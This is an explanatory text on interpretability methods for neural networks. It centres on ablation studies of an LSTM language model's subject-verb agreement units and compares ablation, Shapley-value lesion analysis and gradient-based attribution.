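In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. Lakretz and colleagues studied how an LSTM gets this right. Their model had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, with no separate training in grammar. For each test sentence, they counted the model as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form, so guessing would score 50%.

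They built simple sentence types from a small vocabulary, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. With 600 sentences, a model that guesses will usually score within four points of 50%. They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing it at zero (the next section discusses whether zero is a good choice) and repeated the tests. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where ablation lowered accuracy by less than ten points.

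| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Disabling either unit does the most damage when another noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. No other unit, when disabled, consistently brought the model down to about chance in these harder sentences. This is hard to attribute to luck, even with 1,300 units to choose from, because a fall of 44 points is about twenty times the sampling error and the same two units are responsible across several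 sentence types.

The researchers next examined how the two units do this. To carry a singular subject to the verb, an LSTM unit could use its gates as follows:

1. At the subject, the forget gate closes, which clears the old value, and the input gate opens if the subject is singular, so that the unit writes a new one.
2. From there to the verb, the input gate stays shut, which keeps out the number of any other noun, and the forget gate stays near 1.
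3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit passes the stored value on.

Averaged over all the test sentences, the recorded gates of unit 988 followed this scheme, and unit 776 did the same for plural subjects, except that the input gate stayed partly open on the first word after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", for example, the second noun determines the number, so shutting the gate after "school" would preserve the wrong number.

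Both units encode their number as a negative value, and their outgoing weights fit this. The weights from unit 988 to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative output raises the probability of those forms. With invented numbers, if the unit outputs −0.7 and has a weight of −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet", it adds 1.4 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.4 from that of "greet". This difference of 2.8 multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by e^2.8, or about 16.

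This division also explains the pattern in the table. Unit 776 stores a strong value only for plural subjects, and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without unit 776, the network loses its long-range signal for plural subjects but keeps the one for singular subjects.

### The rest of the circuit

Ablating the two units does not spoil agreement in "the boys greet", which suggests that other units also carry information about number. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a probe to read the subject's number from all the other units. The probe worked well for a few words after the subject, but it became systematically wrong at a second noun with the opposite number, which means that these units now carried the second noun's number instead.

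Ten such short-range units were found in the second layer. Their outgoing weights separate singular and plural verbs in the same way as those of the long-range pair. Each unit encodes the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is enough to choose the verb in "the boys greet" but points to the wrong form in "the boys near the car greet", where the most recent noun is singular. Ablating all ten together reduced performance on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units, although no single unit was indispensable for those sentences.

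The short-range units may also cause the model's errors. The researchers observed, without giving a count, that the long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb. A test with names also supports this explanation. In sentences like "the boys near Pat greet", the intact model was right 68.9% of the time, and ablating the plural unit reduced this to 39.9%. This is well below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that the remaining units tended to favour the number of the nearer noun.

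The gates of the long-range units need to open and shut at the words where the dependency between subject and verb begins and ends. To find what controls this timing, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled 4,033 words in 1,303 sentences with the number of grammatical phrases open at that point, choosing the words so that this number did not simply rise with position in the sentence. A linear probe accounted for 85% of the variation in the number of open phrases (R² = 0.85), and a small group of units had exceptionally large weights in the probe.

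In one of these "syntax units", number 1150, the cell state rose from the subject until the main verb and dropped right afterwards. It did so even when other nouns and verbs came in between, as in "the boy that watches the dogs greets the guy".

The weights from unit 1150 to the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for all incoming recurrent weights of the same kind. Its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored. When it turns negative after the verb, the same weights push the gates the other way, and the number units become ready for a new subject.

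Some invented numbers show how strong this control can be. Suppose unit 1150 adds 4 to the sum inside a number unit's forget gate and subtracts 4 from the sum inside its input gate, and the other terms in each sum add up to zero. Then f = σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and i = σ(−4) ≈ 0.02. Over five words, the number unit keeps about 91% of its stored value and takes in very little. If unit 1150 changes sign, the two gates swap values, and the next word replaces nearly all of the stored value.

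The singular and plural number units also inhibit each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates. Because the units carry negative values, an active singular unit tends to close the plural unit's gates, and vice versa. This helps prevent the two from sending contradictory signals.

There is evidence that units 776 and 988 are selective and have a causal role, and much of their mechanism is supported too. The evidence for unit 1150 is less complete. Ablating the whole group of syntax units did more damage than ablating random groups of the same size in four of the five harder tests, and the difference was just short of significant in the fifth (p = 0.052). But when the researchers ablated 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, only the two number units produced a consistent collapse. Perhaps the number units receive enough timing information from elsewhere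 to work without unit 1150. The claim that unit 1150 controls them therefore rests mainly on its activity and weights, which are unusually clear but do not show that the number units depend on it.

According to a footnote in the paper, the key findings about this circuit held when the researchers trained the same model with other seeds and different settings. The footnote gives no figures, so it is unclear whether every network had exactly one unit for each number or how large the effects were.

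*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), by members of the same group, set out to replicate the English results in an Italian model. Italian adjectives and participles also agree with nouns in gender, so the researchers predicted that the model would have long-range gender units with the same resistance to intervening nouns. They also argue that, because the model handles long-distance agreement correctly, units similar to the English syntax unit must control its number units. That is reasonable, but it infers the mechanism from the model's behaviour, whereas the English study had evidence from the weights. Other researchers have used gradients to trace the path from subject to verb, as a later section describes.

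### Finding units by how long they retain context

Researchers found all the units so far by searching for a property they had in mind. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, tried to find important units without deciding in advance what they should mean. They used the same English language model as Lakretz and colleagues and asked how long each unit remains affected by earlier text.

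The test used 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with ", and" in the middle. The model read the second half of each sentence after its original first half and after first halves taken from elsewhere in the novel. Because the second half was identical each time, any difference in a unit's activity had to come from the earlier context. A unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for this difference to halve.

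Of the 635 second-layer units that Chien and colleagues could measure, about 70% had a timescale under three words, and only about 13% had one above seven words. Syntax unit 1150 had a timescale of about seven words, in 64th place, and the two number units had timescales of only about three words, in 129th place. These timescales seem short for units that carry information over a distance, probably because the second half of the sentence usually starts a new clause with a new subject, whose number replaces the old one. If so, a timescale reflects both how long a unit *can* hold information and how soon the text causes the unit to discard it. When the researchers replaced the comma with a full stop in another test, most units immediately lost nearly all trace of the earlier text.

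The researchers then looked at the recurrent weights and found that units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections to the input and forget gates of other units (r = 0.31). Unit 1150 had the most. From the strongest connections, they extracted a core of nine densely connected units, which they called "controllers". They called ten other units "integrators". These had very long timescales, and their outgoing weights were close to the average pattern of the layer.

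To test whether the groups mattered, they ablated each one and measured the change in the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random units from the same layer. They used 100 batches of text, each with 1,000 words or punctuation marks. Over the whole text, removing the controllers did more damage than removing random units, but at the last word of a sentence it did less. Removing the integrators did less damage overall than removing random units, but slightly more at the ends of sentences, where the most context has built up.

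The difference for the controllers over the whole text was 4.85 standard deviations, but these measure variation between batches of text. The extra damage was therefore very consistent from one batch to the next, but the figure doesn't show how large it was or how much it would vary with a different random set of units. The researchers also chose the controllers for their strong connections, so removing them should do more damage than removing random units, whatever the controllers compute. A comparison with equally well-connected units outside the core would have been more informative. The evidence for the integrators is weaker still, since their predicted effect at the ends of sentences was only a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.017).

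Results from other models are mixed. A character-level LSTM had a core of controllers but no central group of integrators. A smaller word-level LSTM, with 100 units per layer, had candidates for both, but its long-timescale units did not have more strong connections than the others. In a GRU network, which uses a simpler kind of gated unit, the researchers found neither integrators nor a link between long timescales and strong connections, though they caution that the network was less well trained. All of these models had a small minority of units with long timescales, so that finding seems the most robust.

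The labels "controller" and "integrator" describe a unit's role in how signals pass through the network, not what the unit represents. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the function of almost all the long-timescale units is unknown. Their method is best seen as a way to list candidates. In this case the list is fairly short and includes a unit that other researchers had found by a different method.

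### Do selective units matter more than others?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave evidence that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance in image networks.

They defined a unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its mean activity for the class of images that activates it most and b is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. In convolutional networks, they treated a whole feature map, which is one pattern detector applied across the image, as a unit.

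In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage done by ablating it. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In both networks, many highly selective units could be removed with hardly any effect.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that rely more on single units tend to generalise worse. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images deteriorated faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. A readable, indispensable unit may therefore be a sign that the network generalises poorly.

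Redundancy makes these results harder to interpret, because when several units carry the same information, ablating them one at a time makes them all look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which researchers ablated units both singly and cumulatively. The single ablations agreed with Morcos's results, but the cumulative ones suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

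Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed selective units, because it starts from a network that already has them. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), therefore penalised selectivity for classes during training. They found that networks did not need it, and that in some cases learning it made them perform worse. However, the paper also cites a study by Ukita of a simpler property, in which ablating units that respond to edges of a particular orientation did more harm than ablating less selective ones. Whether networks need selective units may depend on what the units are selective for.

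These experiments used image classifiers, which carry no memory from one step to the next, so they can't settle the question for LSTMs. In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the short-range units are highly selective for number, but the model still works without any one of them. The long-range pair is just as selective, and in some sentences it is indispensable. This dependence on two units did not come with poor generalisation, since the intact model was right in 87% to 99% of the hard sentences in the table.

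Units can also be meaningful despite a low correlation between selectivity and importance, because Morcos and colleagues measured importance by the average error over a whole test set, which a unit with a specific role may hardly affect. Lakretz and colleagues found such a unit. Besides their constructed sentences, they tested the model on sentences from real text, which mix many kinds of agreement. Ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy on these from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit lowered it by less than ten points. The singular unit's importance was clear only in sentences where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb.

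## What does ablation show, from one unit up to a whole layer?

Ablation disables part of a network to test whether a behaviour depends on it. The result is clearest when the behaviour collapses and similar ablations elsewhere leave it intact, as happened with the two number units. When ablating a single unit changes nothing, that unit may be irrelevant, or other units may carry the same information. Ablating a whole layer leaves no unit in that layer to compensate, but it doesn't show which units matter.

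An ablation experiment takes five steps:

1. Express the behaviour as a number, such as the percentage of correct verbs or the points an agent scores.
2. Choose the units to ablate.
3. Choose the value that replaces their activity.
4. Choose the time steps at which to replace it.
5. Run the intact and the altered network on the same inputs and compare the numbers.

The choice of measure affects what the experiment can detect. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of the correct verb form against the wrong one from 3 to 1. The correct form's share of their combined probability falls from 95% to 73%, but it is still the more probable form, so a count of correct verbs would show no effect.

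### What to put in place of the activity

Zeroing a unit can change the network's output even if the unit carries no information. Suppose a unit outputs 0.8 at every step, whatever the input, and has a weight of 2 to the score of some word. It adds a constant 1.6 to that score, and the rest of the network has adapted to this constant during training. Zeroing the unit removes the 1.6 and divides the odds of that word by e^1.6, or about 5. Mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average activity, has no effect here because the average is also 0.8.

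A third common method, resampling, substitutes the unit's value on another, randomly chosen input. A simple model shows how the three compare. If the rest of the network responds linearly and the damage grows with the square of the change, a unit with mean μ and variance s² gives these average amounts of damage:

| Replacement | Average damage | Unit fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | s² + μ² | 0.64 |
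| Mean | s² | 0 |
| Resampled value | 2s² | 0 |

Resampling does twice the damage of the mean because both the original value and its replacement vary.

Real networks are not linear, so the mean need not be the least harmful replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input, and it is the only part of the damage that reflects the component's importance. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later parts of the network respond as if to a different input, or put them in a state that no input would produce.

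To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because the expected damage of a random replacement is an average over constants, and none of them does less damage than the best one. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which it had to supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the three usual methods came from the replacement values.

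*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared ablation methods by disabling a random half of the attention neurons in four transformers. Three are language models (OPT, Mistral and RoBERTa) and one classifies images (ViT). Besides the usual replacements, the paper tested replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

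| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Value on random characters or pixels | 26.0 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 39.3 |

Setting the neurons to zero worked nearly as well as setting them to their mean, probably because most of these neurons vary around zero. Resampling did the most damage, but the resampled values came from random characters and pixels, which disrupt the model more than values from ordinary sentences and pictures would.

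Other comparisons do not produce a consistent ranking. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that a reduced model had to retain more components to perform well. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Perhaps zero was a more typical value for those units, since many units in image networks are often exactly zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but calls zero an arbitrary value, and therefore repeats its main experiments with the mean. This seems wise, since a result that holds under only one replacement value may be due to spoofing.

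None of these networks is an LSTM. Zero is a more natural replacement for an LSTM unit's output, because the unit outputs zero whenever its output gate is closed, but zero is not always neutral.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a scale for judging this. The scale uses pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as a true statement and a false variant of it. A "dose" of +1 is a unit's value on the actual input, −1 is its value on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, where the unit no longer distinguishes the two. For example, an LSTM unit might output 0.9 after singular subjects and 0.3 after plural ones, so the midpoint is 0.6. In a singular sentence, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −2. This replaces the singular signal with a plural signal stronger than any plural subject would produce, rather than removing the number signal. In a plural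 sentence, the same ablation gives a dose of +2 and might help the model choose the right verb.

In the model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the singular unit stores a strong value only for singular subjects, so zeroing it left it roughly as it would be for a plural subject. The resulting collapse is unlikely to be a general effect of zeroing, because zeroing units outside the long-range pair caused no comparable collapse. Mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average value, would have left a weak singular signal in every sentence, including those with plural subjects.

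The mean also depends on which inputs researchers average over. If all the inputs have singular subjects, the singular unit's mean is its usual value for singular subjects, so substituting it will hardly affect singular sentences. Researchers can also use one mean for all time steps or a separate mean for each. If a unit's value falls steadily along each line of text, a separate mean for each position preserves the unit's information about position, while a single mean removes it.

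### Silencing the output, erasing the memory or holding a gate

"Setting an LSTM unit to zero" can mean setting its output h or its stored value c to zero. Suppose a unit stores c = 2 and has gates f = 1, i = 0 and o = 1, so it outputs tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. The table shows the effect of intervening only at step 5, with the unit's gates back at their usual values at step 6.

| Intervention at step 5 | c after step 5 | h at step 5 | h at step 6 |
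|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Set h to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Set c to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the output gate at 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Hold the forget gate at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing a unit's output h removes that output for one step, while zeroing its cell state c erases the stored value. Zeroing either one at every step has the same effect, because o × tanh(0) = 0 whatever the value of the output gate o. Under mean ablation the two still differ, because fixing h at its mean makes the unit's output constant, but fixing c at its mean lets the output vary with the output gate, so the unit can still transmit any information that gate carries.

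Ablating a unit at only some steps can test an explanation of how it works. If a number unit stores the subject's number until the verb, erasing its cell state c between the subject and the verb should ruin agreement. Zeroing its output h over the same words, but leaving h intact at the step just before the verb, should do much less harm. It might do some, because h also feeds the gates of other units in the layer. To separate this effect from h's direct effect on the prediction, a researcher can zero h only in the input to the output layer, or only in the input to the LSTM layer's own recurrent weights.

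*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes replacing an activation in a single run from editing the weights, which alters every run. Deleting all of an LSTM unit's outgoing weights has the same effect on the outputs as zeroing its activation h at every step, but only changes to the activation can be limited to certain steps.

Fixing a gate's value tests how a unit uses its memory. With the input gate at 0, the unit can't store anything new, but the forget gate still controls how much of the old value it keeps. With the forget gate fixed at its average, the unit still has a memory but forgets at the same rate at every step.

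Kousar and Zia (2026) ran a similar test on an image network in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. The network's Mamba blocks carry a state from one image patch to the next. Much like an LSTM's gates, they use the current input to set how that state is updated and read. When the researchers replaced these settings with averages in one block at a time, accuracy fell by at most 0.23 percentage points. When they removed only the settings' dependence on the image, in all Mamba blocks at once, the loss was 20–32% of what these blocks contribute. Most of the contribution therefore came from processing that did not need to adapt to the image.

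### Whole-layer ablation and memory resets

Whole-layer ablation replaces the outputs of all units in a layer at once. It removes the layer's information whether one unit carries it, ten units carry copies of it, or hundreds encode it as a pattern, so it requires no assumption about single units. If the behaviour remains, it doesn't depend on that layer's information, at least for the inputs tested. If the behaviour fails, the interpretation depends on whether the input has another route to the output.

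In the language model of Lakretz and colleagues, every word has to pass through both LSTM layers to affect the prediction. Fixing all 650 outputs of the second layer would therefore make the model give the same next-word probabilities after any text. It would always prefer the same form of a verb, so it would score exactly 50% on a balanced agreement test, and it would also fail at everything else that depends on context. Because the architecture guarantees this result, the ablation would not help to locate grammatical number or anything else.

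Ablating a whole LSTM layer is informative when a path bypasses the layer. Some networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In some game-playing agents, the image features go both to the LSTM and directly to the layer that chooses actions, so ablating the LSTM layer shows how much the agent can do without it.

A memory reset is informative even without a bypass. The researcher clears c and h between time steps, so the layer responds to each input as if it were the first. Both must be cleared because the previous h feeds into the gates and the candidate value and could carry information from one step to the next.

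If all LSTM layers of a language model are reset before every word, the model has to predict the next word from the current one alone. It could still get the verb right in "the boys greet", where the current word is "boys", but in "the boys near the car greet" the current word is "car", and "boys" can no longer affect the prediction. If only one layer is reset, the others still hold information about earlier words. Resetting each layer in turn can show which layer's memory the behaviour depends on, although resetting one layer may have little effect if another holds the same information.

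For example, imagine an agent that walks along a corridor and dodges obstacles. A coloured light at the entrance briefly shows which of two doors at the far end hides a reward. The agent's image features go both to an LSTM layer and directly to the layer that chooses actions. These are its invented scores:

| Network | Obstacles avoided | Correct door |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 98% |
| LSTM memory reset at every step | 93% | 50% |
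| All LSTM outputs fixed at their means | 60% | 50% |
| Random actions | 30% | 50% |

Resetting the memory lowers the door score from 98% to 50%, which is chance level, so choosing the right door depends on information that the LSTM layer carries between time steps. Dodging obstacles hardly requires memory, since the reset lowers the obstacle score by only two points. Fixing the layer's outputs lowers it by another 33 points, so dodging does depend on the layer's response to the current image.

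The fully ablated agent still avoids 60% of obstacles, 30 percentage points more than an agent that acts at random. This could come from the bypass, or from a fixed tendency such as keeping to the left. Without a bypass, the ablated agent would choose its actions with the same probabilities at every step, so the 60% would only measure how well it does without seeing the obstacles.

Single resets at different times can show when the agent needs its memory. A reset just before the light appears should do no harm, but one just after the light goes out should leave the agent guessing which door to choose. A researcher could also reset the memory every 10 steps, then every 20, then every 40, to find out how long the agent needs to retain other information.

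Resetting the memory can also mislead. The memory is normally clear only at the start of an episode, so after a reset the agent may behave as if it had just entered the corridor. A good check is to replace its cell state c and hidden state h with those from an episode in which the light was the other colour. If the agent then goes to the other door, the memory specifies which door to choose, and general disruption can't explain the result.

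A layer's importance can't be estimated by adding up the effects of its parts. Kousar and Zia replaced the outputs of all the Mamba blocks, or all the attention blocks, with their means. Residual connections bypass these blocks, so the network kept working to some degree. Ablating the blocks together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum from ablating them one at a time.

### When either of two units is enough

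Redundancy is one reason for such a gap. Suppose units A and B both track whether a quotation is open, and the model closes quotations correctly as long as either unit works. Ablating either one alone has an effect of 0, but ablating both has an effect of 1.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, gives both A and B credit. The calculation starts with all units ablated, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one improves performance when it returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all orders. Whichever of A and B returns first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

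If the model needed both units, they would also get 0.5 each, because whichever returned second would add 1. But ablating either unit alone would then have an effect of 1. The Shapley value measures each unit's share of the credit, but it doesn't distinguish substitutes, where either unit is enough, from partners, where both are needed. Subtracting the performance with each unit alone from the performance with both intact tells them apart. In this example, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for substitutes and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for partners.

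Researchers first applied these ideas to recurrent networks that controlled simulated agents. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) used an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights of networks with 15 to 50 neurons and no LSTM gates. The agents' environment was a grid with poison everywhere and food in one corner.

Successful agents had a "command neuron". When the researchers held it active, the agent explored in straight lines, and when they held it silent, the agent grazed in a small area, wherever it was on the grid. This is stronger evidence for a specific role than a drop in score would be, because each setting produced a recognisable behaviour. In agents that couldn't sense their position, the neuron fell silent after a meal and then gradually became more likely to fire, so it acted as a memory of the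 last meal. These agents also outperformed the best memoryless programs the researchers could find, which is evidence of memory that doesn't depend on ablation.

To work out how much each neuron contributed, *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) measured performance after many lesions (ablations), each of which disabled several neurons. Its algorithm gives each neuron a contribution, adds up the contributions of the intact neurons, and uses a curve that never falls to convert the sum into a prediction of performance. For the two redundant units, contributions of 0.5 each and a curve that reaches 1 at a sum of 0.5 would predict every outcome correctly.

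They first tried this on a ten-neuron network that they had built with redundancy. Lesioning one neuron at a time failed to show the importance of three neurons, and the correlation between activity and performance was high for a neuron with no significant role. The algorithm avoided both mistakes using results from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the actual results. On three evolved controllers, the correlations were above 0.99, and the algorithm assigned the command neuron a high contribution each time.

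The output neurons posed the same problem as an LSTM layer without a bypass, because disabling them would stop the agent from moving. The researchers therefore left them connected to the agent's motors and cut only their influence on the rest of the network. The agent's memory depended on this feedback in two of the three controllers, but in the third the feedback contributed almost nothing.

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) reported that the contributions it calculated predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than the classical single-lesion approach did. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) based the contributions on the Shapley value, in a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

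In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (2006), Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin measured how much each neuron contributed in agents that had to wait on a piece of food for an exact number of steps before eating. To remove a neuron's information but keep its typical level of activity, they made it fire at random at its usual average rate instead of silencing it. As the required wait grew from one step to six, the contributions became more evenly spread over the neurons. Single-unit explanations may therefore become harder to find as a task demands more memory.

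### What single lesions miss, and what it costs to find it

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show that single ablations can mislead even in a network of 19 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm built the network to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human.

Neuron 0 produces the action "do nothing". Disabling it had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself hurt performance more than any other single lesion. This connection normally inhibits neuron 0. Without it, an input from another neuron drove neuron 0 so strongly that the agent stopped acting. When the researchers also cut that input, performance recovered.

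We can simplify this to four cases to show how the Shapley values are calculated. Performance is 0 when the input is intact and the inhibition is cut, and 1 in the other three cases. Starting with both connections cut, restoring the input first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and restoring the inhibition then raises it back to 1. If the inhibition is restored first, performance stays at 1 throughout. Averaging each connection's effect over the two orders gives the inhibition a Shapley value of 0.5 and the input −0.5. Ablating the input alone has no effect, so a single lesion would not reveal that the input can lower performance.

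Fakhar and Hilgetag's full analysis, with 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 as the most important. They conclude that single lesions give biased results. But the single-lesion result also seems correct, since the intact network can do without neuron 0. A Shapley value averages over networks missing anywhere from none to all of their units, and a unit may matter much more in those than in the intact network. A single ablation is better for predicting what happens when one unit fails, while Shapley values help reveal backups and interactions.

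The number of tests grows quickly with the number of units ablated together. The language model with 1,300 LSTM units requires 1,300 single ablations, 844,350 ablations of pairs and about 365 million of triples. At one second per test, the singles take 22 minutes, the pairs nearly ten days and the triples more than eleven years. An exact Shapley value requires testing all 2^1,300 combinations, a number with 392 digits. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* presents variants of the method for large networks. Estimating the values from 1,000 random orders still takes about 1.3 million tests, or 15 days. Ablating groups of units that share some property is usually more practical, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the ten short-range number units.

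### When the damage is misleading

Even with a carefully chosen replacement, an ablation can do damage that has little to do with what the units computed. Kousar and Zia tested for this by taking the change that mean ablation would make to each block's output, shuffling its values among the channels, and adding the shuffled version instead. This change has the same size and is applied at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

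In DeiT-Small, a transformer for images, the real ablation of a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. In the smallest MambaVision network, the average difference was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. This is partly because ablating one block there reduced accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which leaves little room for a difference. Still, the accuracy lost in that network is weak evidence of what any single block computed. The same test would work for a group of LSTM units, with the changes shuffled among them.

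*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods push a network's activity outside its natural distribution. This can be harmless if later parts of the network ignore the difference, or harmful if it activates a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the distance from natural activity can't distinguish the two cases, because it increases in both.

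Measuring this distance can still reveal gross disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the activity it altered in a language model had nearly the same overall size as the original and a cosine similarity to it above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. But the natural activity on different inputs was also almost parallel, with similarities mostly between 0.997 and 1. Because cosine similarity barely distinguishes one input from another here, it is unlikely to detect that an intervention has substituted the wrong information.

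Ablation can also do too little damage, because other components seem to compensate. In language models, this is called the Hydra effect or self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* argues that ablation then measures a component's importance in a network that has already repaired part of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues explain the apparent repair without assuming that anything switches on in response. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. When the researchers changed the signal in these core neurons, the contributions of many later components changed along a straight line:

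contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on it, and γ is the slope. Suppose a component has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model, λ = 1 and the component contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, against the verdict. When an ablation removes the core's signal, λ = 0 and the component contributes 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

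Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, but the relationship was linear only within the range of natural activity.

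An LSTM could contain counterweights too. The singular and plural number units inhibit each other, so ablating one should make it easier for the other to store a value. To measure how much this affects the result, a researcher can record the second unit's activity in the intact network, then hold the unit at those values while ablating the first. If the damage differs from that of ablating the first unit alone, the second unit's response was masking or adding to the first unit's effect.

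## How do gradients point to the units responsible for a behaviour?

Ablating units one at a time takes a separate run of the network for every unit, and for every time step if timing matters. Gradients can estimate all of these effects from one forward and one backward pass. The estimates are good where the output changes roughly in proportion to a unit's activity, and poor where the unit, or a gate it controls, is close to its limit. Unfortunately, an LSTM unit that holds its memory well tends to have gates close to their limits.

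### Estimating an ablation from a slope

A researcher first expresses the behaviour as a single number F, such as the score that a language model gives to the correct verb form minus the score it gives to the wrong one. If a unit has activity a and an ablation would change it to a′, the effect is approximately:

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

The derivative ∂F/∂a is the slope of F at the unit's actual activity, a. Multiplying it by the change in activity gives a first-order estimate of the change in F, because it uses the tangent at a instead of the true curve. For zero ablation, a′ = 0, so the estimated change in F is −a × ∂F/∂a. Without the minus sign, this is gradient times activity, which estimates how much the unit adds to F. For mean ablation, the change in activity is the mean minus a, so the estimate depends on the choice of replacement value.

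The estimate is exact if F is a linear function of the unit's activity. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a singular unit outputs −0.7 and has a weight of −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet". If F is the score of "greets" minus that of "greet", its derivative with respect to the unit's output is −4, and gradient times activity is −0.7 × −4 = 2.8. Silencing the unit at that step lowers F by exactly 2.8, because its output reaches the word scores through weights alone. The unit's effect through later time steps also passes through gates and tanh functions, so the estimate of that effect is approximate.

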